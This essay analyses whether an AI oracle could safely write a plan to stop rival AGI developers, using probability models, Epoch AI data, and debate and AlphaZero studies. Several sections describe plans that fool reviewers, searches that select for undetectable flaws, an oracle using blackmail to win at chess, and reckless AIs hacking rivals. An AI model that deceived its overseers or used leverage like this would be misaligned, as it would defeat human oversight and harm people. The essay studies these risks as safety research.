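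The oracle could also supply one missing fact, as the officer with the shipping figures did. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this idea when he talked to Ngo. He imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as people send them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He said people would then have a plausible though uncertain way to save the world, by trying to build a shallow AI that finds the proof through sheer memory and search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He said he would be extremely interested in any pivotal act that needed only an AI that proves theorems.

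The theorem is safe to ask for because a computer can check the proof mechanically and the operators know exactly what to do with it. Similarly, the operators would have to be able to confirm a fact about rival builders without trusting the oracle, and the familiar steps that follow would have to be enough to stop the rivals. The fact might be the location of a hidden data centre, or a flaw in the method that every rival relies on to control its AI. The flaw is more promising because the rivals don't want to die either, and some might stop without being forced if they could verify it themselves. But Yudkowsky's example works only because the aliens do everything else, and no one has identified a fact that would serve the same purpose here.

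### Defending against rivals without stopping them

The operators could leave the rivals alone and protect everyone from whatever those rivals build. This would count as a pivotal act if it prevented the catastrophe. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that good people will use powerful good AIs to stop bad people from making powerful bad ones. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that there may be no powerful good AIs, because nobody may know how to build one.

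In his 2022 essay "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?", Byrnes considers a harder case, in which careful groups know how to control their AIs but other groups are reckless. He is pessimistic that the careful groups could protect the world with AIs that stick to the law and accepted norms.

An AI that follows the rules can't break into a rival's computers to find out what is running there, and it may have to wait for a person to approve each step. A reckless AI can break in anywhere and act at once, whatever harm this causes. The defender must also block every route to catastrophe, while the attacker needs only one. If there are 100 routes and the defender has a 99 per cent chance of blocking each, independently of the others, it has only a 37 per cent chance of blocking them all.

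The defender has some advantages. It will probably have been running for longer, on more hardware, and it will have the support of the police. A reckless AI may also strike too early. If it expects its makers to replace it within months, it may prefer a poor chance of success to none, and its failure would warn everybody else. Governments can also change the rules, and an AI that is not allowed to enter a rival's data centre can still help draft a law that sends inspectors in. So a defender that follows the rules has a reasonable chance if there is a survivable warning and governments act on it quickly, but new rules will come too late if the first serious attack is decisive.

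### How much stopping is enough

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records what eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thought of Yudkowsky's points. They disagreed with each other about whether narrow AI is insufficient and whether weak pivotal acts exist. Those who agreed with him that there are no weak pivotal acts attached conditions. One agreed if a pivotal act has to prevent any other AGI from ever coming into existence. Another agreed if it has to be a single, powerful action that changes the whole situation.

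As a group, they rejected that picture of a pivotal act. They accepted that somebody must end the period of acute risk, but did not accept that a few people have to do it alone with a single action. One thought that "an understandable human-timescale strategy is probably enough", and another thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate. One crux they listed was how powerful a plan has to be to save the world.

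None of them put a number on this, but a simple model shows what depends on it. Suppose there are n rivals, and each has the same chance h of causing a disaster in any month, independently of the others. The chance of getting through t months without a disaster is:

P(no disaster) = (1 − h)^(n × t)

The table below assumes six rivals, each with a monthly chance of 1 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

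| What the plan achieves | No disaster in 24 months | No disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | under 0.1% |
| Stops one rival | 30% | 0.2% |
| Halves every rival's monthly chance | 49% | 3% |
| Stops five rivals | 79% | 30% |
| Stops all six | 100% | 100% |

Over two years, a plan that makes every rival half as dangerous doubles the chance of avoiding disaster, although every rival is still at work at the end. It does much better than a plan that shuts down one rival, and about as well as one that shuts down three. It still doesn't meet the definition of a pivotal act, and neither does a plan that stops five of the six rivals. Operators with nothing better should still want either plan. Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that such plans are too weak to count as pivotal acts, but not the claim that they are too weak to be worth carrying out.

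The ten-year figures support his argument, however. If a single rival keeps going, with a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster each month, the chance of avoiding disaster for ten years is 30 per cent. Partial plans gain time, but that time is useful only if something else happens during it.

That something could be better safety methods or tighter laws rather than a pivotal act. Suppose that, as a result, every rival's monthly chance of causing a disaster halves each year. The chance of never having a disaster is then about 24 per cent. A plan that also halves all the monthly chances from the start raises it to 49 per cent. So a weak plan can have a lasting effect when the danger is already shrinking, but has almost none in the long run when the danger is constant.

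In the model, the rivals are also equally reckless. If one instead has a monthly risk of 4 per cent and the other five have 0.4 per cent each, the total risk is the same as before, and the chance of avoiding disaster for two years without a plan is 23 per cent. Stopping only the reckless one raises that chance to 62 per cent. This is encouraging for a conservative plan, provided the operators can tell which rival is the reckless one and no other takes its place.

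Constant monthly rates make sense if AI becomes dangerous gradually. If it goes from harmless to lethal within a few weeks, the monthly chances may be close to zero before that change and very high afterwards. A plan that reduces the danger gradually would then have hardly any time to work.

### The rivals in 2026

The number of real rivals depends on how far behind a developer can be and still count as one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes at least nine developers in its 2026 data on leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are American, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese. If one of these nine owned the oracle, the other eight would be its rivals. In the model above, having eight rivals lowers the two-year chance of avoiding disaster from 24 to 15 per cent.

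Several AI builders have models of similar ability. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than the differences between them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152. Newer models have since scored higher. A company that stopped only one of its closest competitors that spring would still have had others at about its level.

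Moonshot publishes its model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Such open-weight models matter a great deal to a plan for stopping rivals, because shutting down the company that made one does not remove the copies.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on a different index the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it, but the best closed model was by then well ahead of both.

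The lag may be longer for the abilities that matter most here. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Comparisons on private tests suggest that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Even a lag of seven or eight months is shorter than the year Yudkowsky imagined between stopping Facebook AI Research and an open-source group destroying the world.

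If these lags hold, a plan that covers only the leading closed developers gains less than a year from when one of them could build a dangerous agent. After that, the plan would have to reach everyone who can download such an agent. A conservative plan has a much better chance if it comes earlier, when it might need to reach only the handful of companies that release the strongest open models.

The plan also has to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model scored within two points of GPT-5 when it came out five months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but if it is roughly right, governments that closed every data centre big enough to train GPT-5 would have left open some that could train a model nearly as good.

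## The argument that plans strong enough to stop rivals are dangerous

If conservative plans won't stop the rivals, the operators can drop the restrictions and ask the oracle for the plan most likely to work. The danger claim is that they shouldn't carry out that plan. Bensinger supports this claim with an argument about what successful plans have in common, and Soares supports it with an argument about what an oracle is able to write down.

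### Drawing a successful plan at random

In a 2023 essay for MIRI, Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in an existing formal language, weighted by length. He argues that if the plan would achieve a superhumanly hard goal, such as whole-brain emulation, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

Part of his reason is instrumental convergence. The resources worth gathering include the food, water, air and sunlight that people need to live, and the threats worth removing include people who might build a rival superintelligence. He adds that achieving a goal this hard usually requires a great deal of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.

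How strong the argument is depends on how much the dangerous steps help. Suppose that each extra bit of length, meaning one more yes-or-no choice, halves a plan's weight. Suppose also that adding "seize the world's power stations" to a plan takes 20 bits. The longer plan then starts with about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. Among plans that succeed, the ratio becomes:

(weight with the seizure) / (weight without it) = 2⁻²⁰ × (chance of success with it) / (chance of success without it)

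If the shorter plan works half the time, adding the seizure can at most double the chance of success, so hardly any successful plans include it. If the shorter plan works once in a billion tries and the longer one once in ten, successful plans with the seizure outweigh those without it by about 95 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument works only for goals that modest plans almost always fail to reach.

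This links the danger claim to the weakness claim. Suppose a plan to persuade governments has one chance in a thousand of stopping the rivals. Seizing the power stations could then multiply the chance of success by at most a thousand, which isn't enough to make up for the plan's extra length. So anyone who thinks modest plans have a fair chance of working also has a reason to doubt that most successful plans are lethal.

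The operators' goal is also worse than Bensinger's because some people are the threat from the start. A plan for whole-brain emulation kills people as a side effect, whereas killing everyone would itself stop rival builders. The oracle needs a longer instruction to rule that out, and the extra steps that protect people do little to stop the rivals.

Safe plans could be extremely rare and still be possible to find. Picking out one plan in ten billion takes about 33 bits of information, only about five times as much as picking out one in 100. A blind search would still be too slow. If one plan in 100 million is good and a person needs ten hours to judge each, finding a good one would take over 100,000 years on average. But people could guide the search towards a safe plan if they could tell which of two bad plans was less dangerous. Researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip in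 a similar way, by having people choose which of two clips looked more like a backflip, long before the robot could do a full one.

### Whether trained models write random plans

Bensinger also thinks current machine learning is on track to produce something more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of people like the mathematician John von Neumann. He concedes in a footnote to his MIRI essay that neither is a particularly good approximation. A person could reject this claim and still accept his first. He says people trust plans in ordinary life because the plans are weak or because human brains made them, and that neither will be true of a powerful AI's plans.

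An obvious objection is that language models learn from what people write, so they may work like people. Bensinger answers that a system can predict people without working like a person, just as a weather model can predict clouds without working like a cloud. He doesn't think it's obvious that systems like GPT could ever invent whole-brain emulation. If they can, he expects that most ways of imitating people that well would involve a complicated, alien process that happens to be good at imitation.

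The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that people are evidence against the second claim. Evolution searched for brains, and brains search for plans, yet human plans don't look random. Bensinger's essay attributes this to a lot of specific machinery in the human brain, which developers would have to copy or replace. Pope also objected that training does not pick evenly from all the networks that fit the data. One response was that training still picks at random, with a different bias. Pope pointed out that anyone could describe any training process that way, including human learning. Concluding that the result is deadly requires saying what the bias is and how it differs from the human one.

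This is a serious gap in the argument. Calling a plan "random" means little without specifying the set it is drawn from, and the set of all writable plans poorly describes what a model trained on human text produces. Another reader suggested that operators could ask the model to predict how a *person* would achieve the goal. Such plans are a very different set from all the plans that would work.

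But this suggestion works best for goals that people could achieve. If nobody has done anything comparable, the model must extrapolate, and Bensinger notes that almost everything one wants from an AI in novel science lies outside its training examples. Experiments can measure how far trained models depart from human behaviour. The random-plan argument can't settle that, and it doesn't establish how likely a real oracle's plan would be to kill anyone. But it is a reason for the operators not to trust a plan merely because it reads as if a person wrote it.

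In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers who use anything like current methods cannot choose what a superintelligent AI will pursue, and that it will probably pursue something that people would find strange and that would kill them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, part of a series about building powerful AIs safely by controlling their motivations and their options. The question in his title matters for oracles because a system can be very unlike a person and still produce harmless plans, as chess programs do.

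Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had earlier suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison for training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. One critic of the book complained that its online material for the relevant chapter contained no reply to this. The breeding comparison is encouraging about behaviour that developers can observe and select, but it is less informative about an oracle's first plan to stop every rival, which they had no chance to select for.

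### Plans too large to write down

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth about asking an oracle for a cure for cancer. Wentworth argued that making the oracle honest and readable doesn't solve the hard part, which is finding a plan that works and isn't hostile to human values. Soares's reply was about whether the oracle could write such a plan at all.

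Suppose a plan depends on 20 successive experiments, each with ten possible results. A complete plan has to cover every sequence of results, or 10²⁰ branches. Surprising results also force researchers to rethink their subject. A scientist does this only for the results that occur, but an oracle that wrote everything in advance would have to do it for every result that might occur. Soares therefore describes a reasoner, meaning a person or machine that can think about new observations, as a way to compress a plan, because the instruction "Do some science and digest the results" can then replace the whole tree of branches.

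He concludes that an oracle facing a large, chaotic problem can return one of four things:

- It reports that it found no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner while events unfold.
- It asks for observations as they come in, and returns one action at a time that people can't interpret by default.

An oracle that finds no plan, or runs out of memory or time, is about as useful as Yudkowsky's rock. If the plan involves running another AI, the operators have to know that the other AI is safe. If the oracle chooses each action as events unfold, it is in the same loop that can turn Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI into an agent. The operators then have to know that the oracle itself is safe, and calling it an oracle reassures them without making it safer.

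Soares doubts that the oracle could get around this by designing a reasoner whose aims anyone could check. If a mind with a clean structure and a clear objective were easy to describe, he asks, why aren't people already building minds that way? He expects AIs that can do enormous damage to arrive before AIs that understand such designs.

He isn't certain that every hard problem is this chaotic. A "stupid amount" of fast trial and error might produce a cure for cancer, and then nobody would need to run a reasoner. But he knows of no pivotal act that looks that easy.

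The reasoner in the plan could also be human. The planners of the smallpox campaign could not list every future outbreak, so they relied on health workers to find cases and decide how to respond. A plan to stop rival AI builders could likewise appoint inspectors and let them decide what to do when they find an undeclared data centre. The operators know much more about what inspectors want than about what a new AI wants. Soares's argument therefore shows that someone or something must make decisions as events unfold, but not that the decision-maker must be an untrustworthy AI. An AI would be needed only if people were too slow or not clever enough to outwit the rivals, which is the weakness claim again.

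### Beating a grandmaster from a book

Soares illustrated his argument with chess. He said that no oracle could tell a player at the start of the game which moves to make, because even chess is too chaotic. If an opponent has about 30 possible replies each turn, full instructions for a 40-move game have about 10⁵⁹ branches.

One reader answered that the instructions might not need to cover every game. The reader thought a good coach could probably write a page of advice that would let a beginner beat them at least once, and that an oracle might do the same against a particular expert by finding unnoticed habits in the expert's play. A casual player was sceptical, arguing that a beginner can't calculate far enough ahead to use such advice, and that when computers surprise strong players with a strange move, following it up takes deep search.

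The discussion turned to whether any book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Players already simplify the game with ideas such as pressure and control of the centre. An optimist thought a superb book might add a hundred more such ideas, explained so well that the beginner would remember them effortlessly and need far less calculation. A sceptic replied that the limit is the reader, and that players often get worse after reading a chess book until they have practised what it taught. The sceptic conceded after hearing of research on machine teaching, in which carefully chosen examples helped learners improve much faster, though it was unclear whether this had any practical use.

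The book might instead lead Carlsen down a sequence of predictable replies. For one well-known opening, the sceptic looked up how often Carlsen, or players in general, had chosen each of six replies, and multiplied the results:

0.73 × 0.72 × 0.83 × 1.00 × 0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 0.20

After six moves, there would be an 80 per cent chance that the position on the board no longer matched the book. Even if every reply were 98 per cent predictable, a 40-move line would have only a 45 per cent chance of lasting to the end. Carlsen could also ruin the scheme by playing one odd move if he suspected what the beginner was doing.

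Soares agreed that a chess plan could probably be compressed to some extent without a full reasoner, and said he had oversimplified. He meant that saying "my AI only generates plans" doesn't answer the main question, which is how the plan became short enough to write down, what kind of thinking it relies on, and why that thinking should lead to anything good. He also endorsed looking for very specific pivotal acts that need only shallow thinking along the way, though he had not found one.

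In chess, written advice stays useful longest when the opponent has few replies, such as when they are in check. This suggests that a plan that leaves rival AI builders waiting for chips is easier to write in advance than one that depends on guessing what their managers will do, because a rival can hire a lawyer in a day but needs more than a year to replace a chip factory. Rivals are still in a better position than a chess opponent, because they aren't limited to a fixed set of moves.

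### The task at which danger begins

Ngo objected that the cancer argument proves too much. He kept the argument but substituted a series of tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), building a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, building a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy.

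The argument has the same structure for every task, but it is plainly wrong for chess. Programs have beaten grandmasters for decades by searching through moves and their consequences, without harming anyone. Ngo thought it very probably failed for the poem too, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Anyone who applies it to a task in between has to explain why that task is more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess.

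One answer was that danger depends on how hard the task is and how much it involves the real world. Chess programs only consider positions on a board, and their designers can define winning exactly. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but barely involves the real world, while starting a billion-dollar company is hard and involves much of it. This answer is sensible, but it doesn't explain why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times as much, and nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure it.

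Another reader showed how planning a chess game could become dangerous. In the example, an oracle that knows about the whole world looks for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. In the first step, the player asks the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair and will reveal it if he wins, so he loses deliberately. The chess is no harder than before, but the plan can now use facts from outside the game, and blackmail is more likely to work than good play. Operators can't avoid this danger by limiting the oracle's knowledge to a narrow subject, because a plan to stop rival AI builders has to deal with companies, governments and the people who run them.

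Ngo was asking about the *first* AI able to do each task, not an arbitrarily powerful one. Humans have taken over the planet but have not yet solved the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. He hoped AIs would have the opposite strengths, so that the first one able to do groundbreaking science would still be relatively poor at taking over the world.

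This is a reasonable hope for an AI that does alignment research. It is less helpful to operators who want to stop every rival, because that job is more like taking over a country than proving a theorem. Like a takeover, it requires predicting what organised opponents will do and defeating their countermeasures. An oracle with the strengths Ngo hopes for would be safer to own, but worse at writing the plans the operators want. They would do better to ask it a scientific question, such as whether the rivals' method for controlling AI has a flaw.

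### The trade-off between useful and safe

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, describe more precisely which tasks they think are dangerous. Both worked at MIRI, but the paper gives only their own views. They call a task hard if very few of the many possible sequences of actions succeed, people can describe it only by the outcome they want, and it keeps presenting new and varied obstacles. Their examples include the Manhattan Project and curing cancer. They don't count writing fairly simple code as hard, and they think an AI can be both useful for it and safe. They admit that difficulty is a spectrum, so their definition narrows Ngo's question but doesn't answer it.

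Like Soares, they argue that a system can't prepare for every obstacle in advance. Working out a strategy when an obstacle appears takes less effort, and requires some way to recognise whether a strategy leads to the goal. A system that has overcome a hundred different obstacles can probably overcome the next one, including one its developers put there on purpose. A system forbidden to make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell, and a plan can kill without using actions that look like killing. Limiting an oracle to familiar steps has the same weakness, because a plan can obey the limit and still do harm.

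Barnett and Gillen write that a constraint has to survive a creative search for loopholes, and that developers can't reliably produce one that does because current training methods give them too little control over what a system learns. They don't claim that good constraints are impossible.

An AI doing new science has to learn facts and skills that nobody gave it. It is safer for a human to stay in charge of what it learns next, but the human then has to understand the problem and the AI's abilities, and the work goes little faster than human research. If the human approves every request without that understanding, the AI is "using the human as a puppet".

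They set the standard for a dramatic improvement at thirty times human speed, at which an AI does about 97 per cent of the work. If people keep a share r of the original work and do it at their usual pace, the project can go at most 1/r times as fast, however quick the AI is. Thirtyfold speed therefore leaves people about 3 per cent. If checking and decisions made up a fifth of the original work, the project could go at most five times as fast.

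Operators with an oracle may not need thirtyfold speed, because they need only one plan in time. If they are a year ahead of their rivals, they can spend three months questioning the oracle about every step and still have nine months to act. The trade-off becomes severe if the lead is short, if the plan is too large to read, or if the rivals' responses force the operators to change the plan every day, so that they must either slow down or do as the oracle says.

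Barnett and Gillen mainly worry about AIs that have goals and would sabotage research or try to escape. An oracle with no goals avoids some of that danger, but people could still approve work that nobody understands. Barnett and Gillen say much of their concern would go away if people understood all of the work. They know of no way to survive careless AI builders without a powerful, aligned AI, though they would welcome being wrong.

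### Searching for a roughly good outcome

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the two disagree about whether a better goal would make the search itself safe. Shah was in "violent agreement" that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning, which means predicting where actions will lead and choosing between them on that basis. He also agreed that this reasoning is a major danger, but only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. He thought there was a real chance that it would end up aimed at a goal good enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, even without much work on alignment.

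If he is right, Bensinger's random draw is the wrong comparison for another reason. It assumes we know only that the plan achieves one hard goal. An oracle that also scored plans by how people would feel about the results would not pick at random from all the plans that achieve the goal.

The goal would not have to be perfect. Suppose that V(p) is how good plan p really is, that U(p) is the score the oracle gives it, and that the two never differ by more than ε. If p\* is the plan with the highest score, then:

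V(p\*) ≥ (the best possible value of V) − 2ε

The best plan's score is at most ε too low and the chosen plan's score is at most ε too high, so the operators lose at most 2ε by not using the best plan. For example, if the plans' true values range from 0 to 100 and no score is wrong by more than 5, the chosen plan is within 10 points of the best available.

However, the guarantee disappears if the score is very wrong about even a few plans. Barnett and Gillen think this kind of mistake leads to disaster, and they expect current training to produce it. Suppose one plan in a million receives a perfect score by mistake, because the score doesn't penalise some way of killing people. A search through 100 random plans has a 0.01 per cent chance of finding such a plan. A search through ten million is almost certain to find one, and will probably choose it. A score that is good enough for a weak search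 can therefore be lethal when used in a strong one.

This argument supports the danger claim better than the random draw does, because it allows for an oracle that has learned human values fairly well. It still rests on an assumption about which plans the oracle misjudges. A strong search does less harm if the plans it misjudges most badly are ones that nobody could carry out or that people would reject at a glance.

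Yudkowsky left open the possibility of avoiding catastrophe without constraining the goals. When Shah wrote in his summary that we should expect catastrophe unless someone found a way to constrain them, Yudkowsky asked him to write "by default" instead, because he doesn't "go around randomly slicing away huge sections of the solution space".

Shah suspected that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would improve. He expected systems to start with many shallow rules of thumb that gradually deepen until they produce the plans Yudkowsky worries about. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, developers will probably see plans with bad but survivable side effects first, and can correct the scoring before they ask for a plan as ambitious as stopping every rival. If the change is sharp, the oracle's plans might look harmless until it can write a lethal one.

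## Whether people can check a plan they could not have written

According to Premise 3, the operators can't tell safe plans from lethal ones by reading them. Yudkowsky defends this premise in three consecutive points of his MIRI essay "AGI Ruin".

He argues that an AI smarter than its operators in some field considers options that would never occur to them, so they can't go through those options themselves. He adds that its output takes effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands, so reading the output doesn't tell people whether the consequences will be good. He then uses the weakness claim to argue that if people can't already carry out a pivotal act, the AI must have worked out something they don't know, at least that this sequence of actions leads to the world they want. Without that knowledge, people can't predict what else the sequence will do. He concludes that there is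 no pivotal output that people could check first and then use safely.

He illustrates the problem with an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They could study a correct drawing of every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole went to the blackboard at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and multiplied two numbers by hand:

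193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Mathematicians already knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime, but nobody had found its factors before Cole. By a well-known account, he spent three years of Sundays looking for them. His audience could check them with a single multiplication.

So people can sometimes check an answer that they could not have found. Cole's answer was easy to check because multiplying his factors settled the only question. With a plan to stop rival builders, the operators have to check both whether it would work and whether it would also cause a disaster. The second check is more like showing that a number has no factors, because the operators have to rule out every disaster, and no single calculation does that.

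Even checking that the plan works is hard when rivals react to it. A chess player can see at a glance that a move is legal, but to confirm that it wins, the player has to find an answer to every reply, then to every reply to that answer, which is most of the work of finding the move.

A proof also differs from a plan in that everything that makes it valid is on the page. To check a plan, the reader has to supply facts about the world, and may get them wrong or not know that they matter. The engineers who chose CFCs, for example, did not know that their effect on the ozone layer mattered.

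Yudkowsky sets the standard too high, however, when he asks whether people can understand *all* the effects of an AI's actions. He is right that nobody could give such a guarantee about an equally smart human who was trying to fool them, but banks still lend money to strangers who may be trying to fool them. They ask for documents that are hard to fake, and refuse the loan if the documents are missing. The operators could likewise reject every plan they can't follow. They would lose some good plans this way, and might lose all the strong ones.

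People may still be able to check some parts of a plan they could not have written. The British officer who counted ocean-going ships in 1917 knew something the Admiralty didn't, and other officers could confirm it from the same port records. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a pivotal plan must contain something people don't know, but it doesn't rule out that they could evaluate the plan once someone told them.

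### How complicated a lethal plan has to be

Rohin Shah replied to Yudkowsky that an oracle's plans might become strong enough to stop rival AI builders before the plans became too complicated for the people carrying them out to foresee the results. A second AI that criticised the plans might lengthen the period in which they are both strong enough and understandable, by helping people foresee more of the results.

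How "complicated" a plan is depends on how far its consequences are from anything its readers have experienced, not simply on its length. Lawyers and officials can predict much of what a thousand-page treaty will do because they have seen other treaties, while there may be no one who can tell what a one-page DNA sequence would do. Shah's reply is therefore most convincing for plans made of laws, contracts and diplomacy, and least convincing for plans that need new technology.

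It also assumes that somebody sees the whole plan. Large organisations divide their work, and a technician who mixes proteins to order may never learn what they are for. An organisation could therefore carry out a plan that all its members would have refused if they had known the whole of it.

But people keep learning about a plan while they carry it out. Suppose a lethal plan has 100 steps and its purpose becomes obvious at step 60. If someone is watching the whole plan and people can undo the first 59 steps, they can stop it before anyone dies. Yudkowsky's air conditioner example leaves out this kind of learning, since thirteenth-century builders who didn't understand the drawing would still have noticed the first cold air.

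### How much judgement a filter needs

If one plan in 100 is good, the odds are 99 to 1 against a plan before anyone reads it. Each bit of reliable judgement in the plan's favour doubles the odds that it is good, so a reader needs about 7 bits (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6) to make the odds even. If only one plan in 10⁸ is good, the reader needs about 27 bits. Being 90 per cent sure takes about three more bits in either case.

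Each extra bit halves the rate at which the judge may wrongly pass a bad plan, so going from 7 bits to 27 cuts the allowed rate by a factor of about a million. The table assumes that the judge passes every good plan.

| Share of plans that are good | Share of bad plans the judge passes | Chance that a plan that passes is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
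| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 91% |

Several reviewers together can supply the bits of evidence needed. Suppose each reviewer approves one bad plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If one plan in 100 is good, approval by two reviewers is enough to give a plan even odds of being good. If only one in 100 million is good, it takes approval by eight.

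But people tend to make the same mistakes, and Yudkowsky stresses in the MIRI essay that human raters' errors are regular and predictable. If one bad plan in 1,000 has some feature that fools everybody, a panel of any size will pass at least that share of bad plans, so it can never supply more than about 10 bits. That is enough if one plan in 100 is good, but far too little if only one in 100 million is. Extra reviewers therefore can't make up for an oracle whose plans are almost never good, and the operators need one whose plans often are. Bensinger's random draw would almost never produce a good plan, but an oracle that had learned from human plans might do much better.

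### When the search selects plans that fool the judge

This arithmetic assumes that the oracle ignores the reviewers when it chooses a plan. Suppose instead that it searches 100 million plans, predicts how the reviewers would judge each, and submits one that they would approve. If only one of those plans is good, and one bad plan in 1,000 would fool every reviewer, the search finds about 100,000 bad plans that would pass alongside the good one. The operators will almost certainly receive a bad plan, because the search removes only those whose faults the reviewers would notice.

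Letting the oracle resubmit rejected plans has a similar effect. If each revision of a bad plan has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the reviewers, the chance that at least one of 100 revisions gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Telling the oracle why each version failed would probably raise that chance. Yudkowsky makes the same point in the MIRI essay, where he says that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect.

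The operators can protect themselves by keeping one check in reserve. They would never use it to train or guide the oracle, and if a plan failed the check, they would abandon the project instead of asking for another draft. Operators who believe their rivals are about to destroy the world would give up a lot by following this rule.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a good place to test whether experts can learn from a far stronger system. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

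AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along worse lines it had considered. They looked for simple patterns that were consistently stronger or consistently weaker in the preferred line, and called each one a concept. They kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because human games might have explained those concepts just as well.

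Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, then studied its calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the calculations and 24 of about 52 afterward. One grandmaster went from none out of 12 to five, while the one who had started best improved by only 6 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

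Schut and colleagues tested only four grandmasters and call the study a proof of concept. They add that the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves.

One of the puzzles shows why a plan can be hard to check one step at a time. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which tempts Black to advance a pawn, and then brings it back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn has advanced and lost if it hasn't. Someone who checked only the first two bishop moves would think they wasted time.

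After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. But in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another. The researchers suspect the players fell back on strategies they knew better.

Finding a strong move is harder than following someone else's, so these scores may understate how well experts could check a plan. However, every solution the grandmasters studied was meant to win. A closer test of the operators' problem would mix AlphaZero's plans with plans that look good but lose 20 moves later, and ask the grandmasters to tell them apart. The grandmasters would have to do this without a chess program, because the operators have no trusted program to predict what a plan to stop their rivals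 will do.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Other experiments test judges who must decide which of two claims is true. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope that each AI will expose the other's mistakes. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

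*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects under debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy didn't help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

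Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. If a judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time about both good and bad plans, a favourable verdict multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 0.576/0.424, or about 1.36, which is 0.44 bits of evidence. Reaching even odds would take 15 independent favourable verdicts if one plan in 100 is good, and about 60 if one in 100 million is. Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting were right 65.3 per cent of the time, which on the same assumption gives 0.9 bits per favourable verdict.

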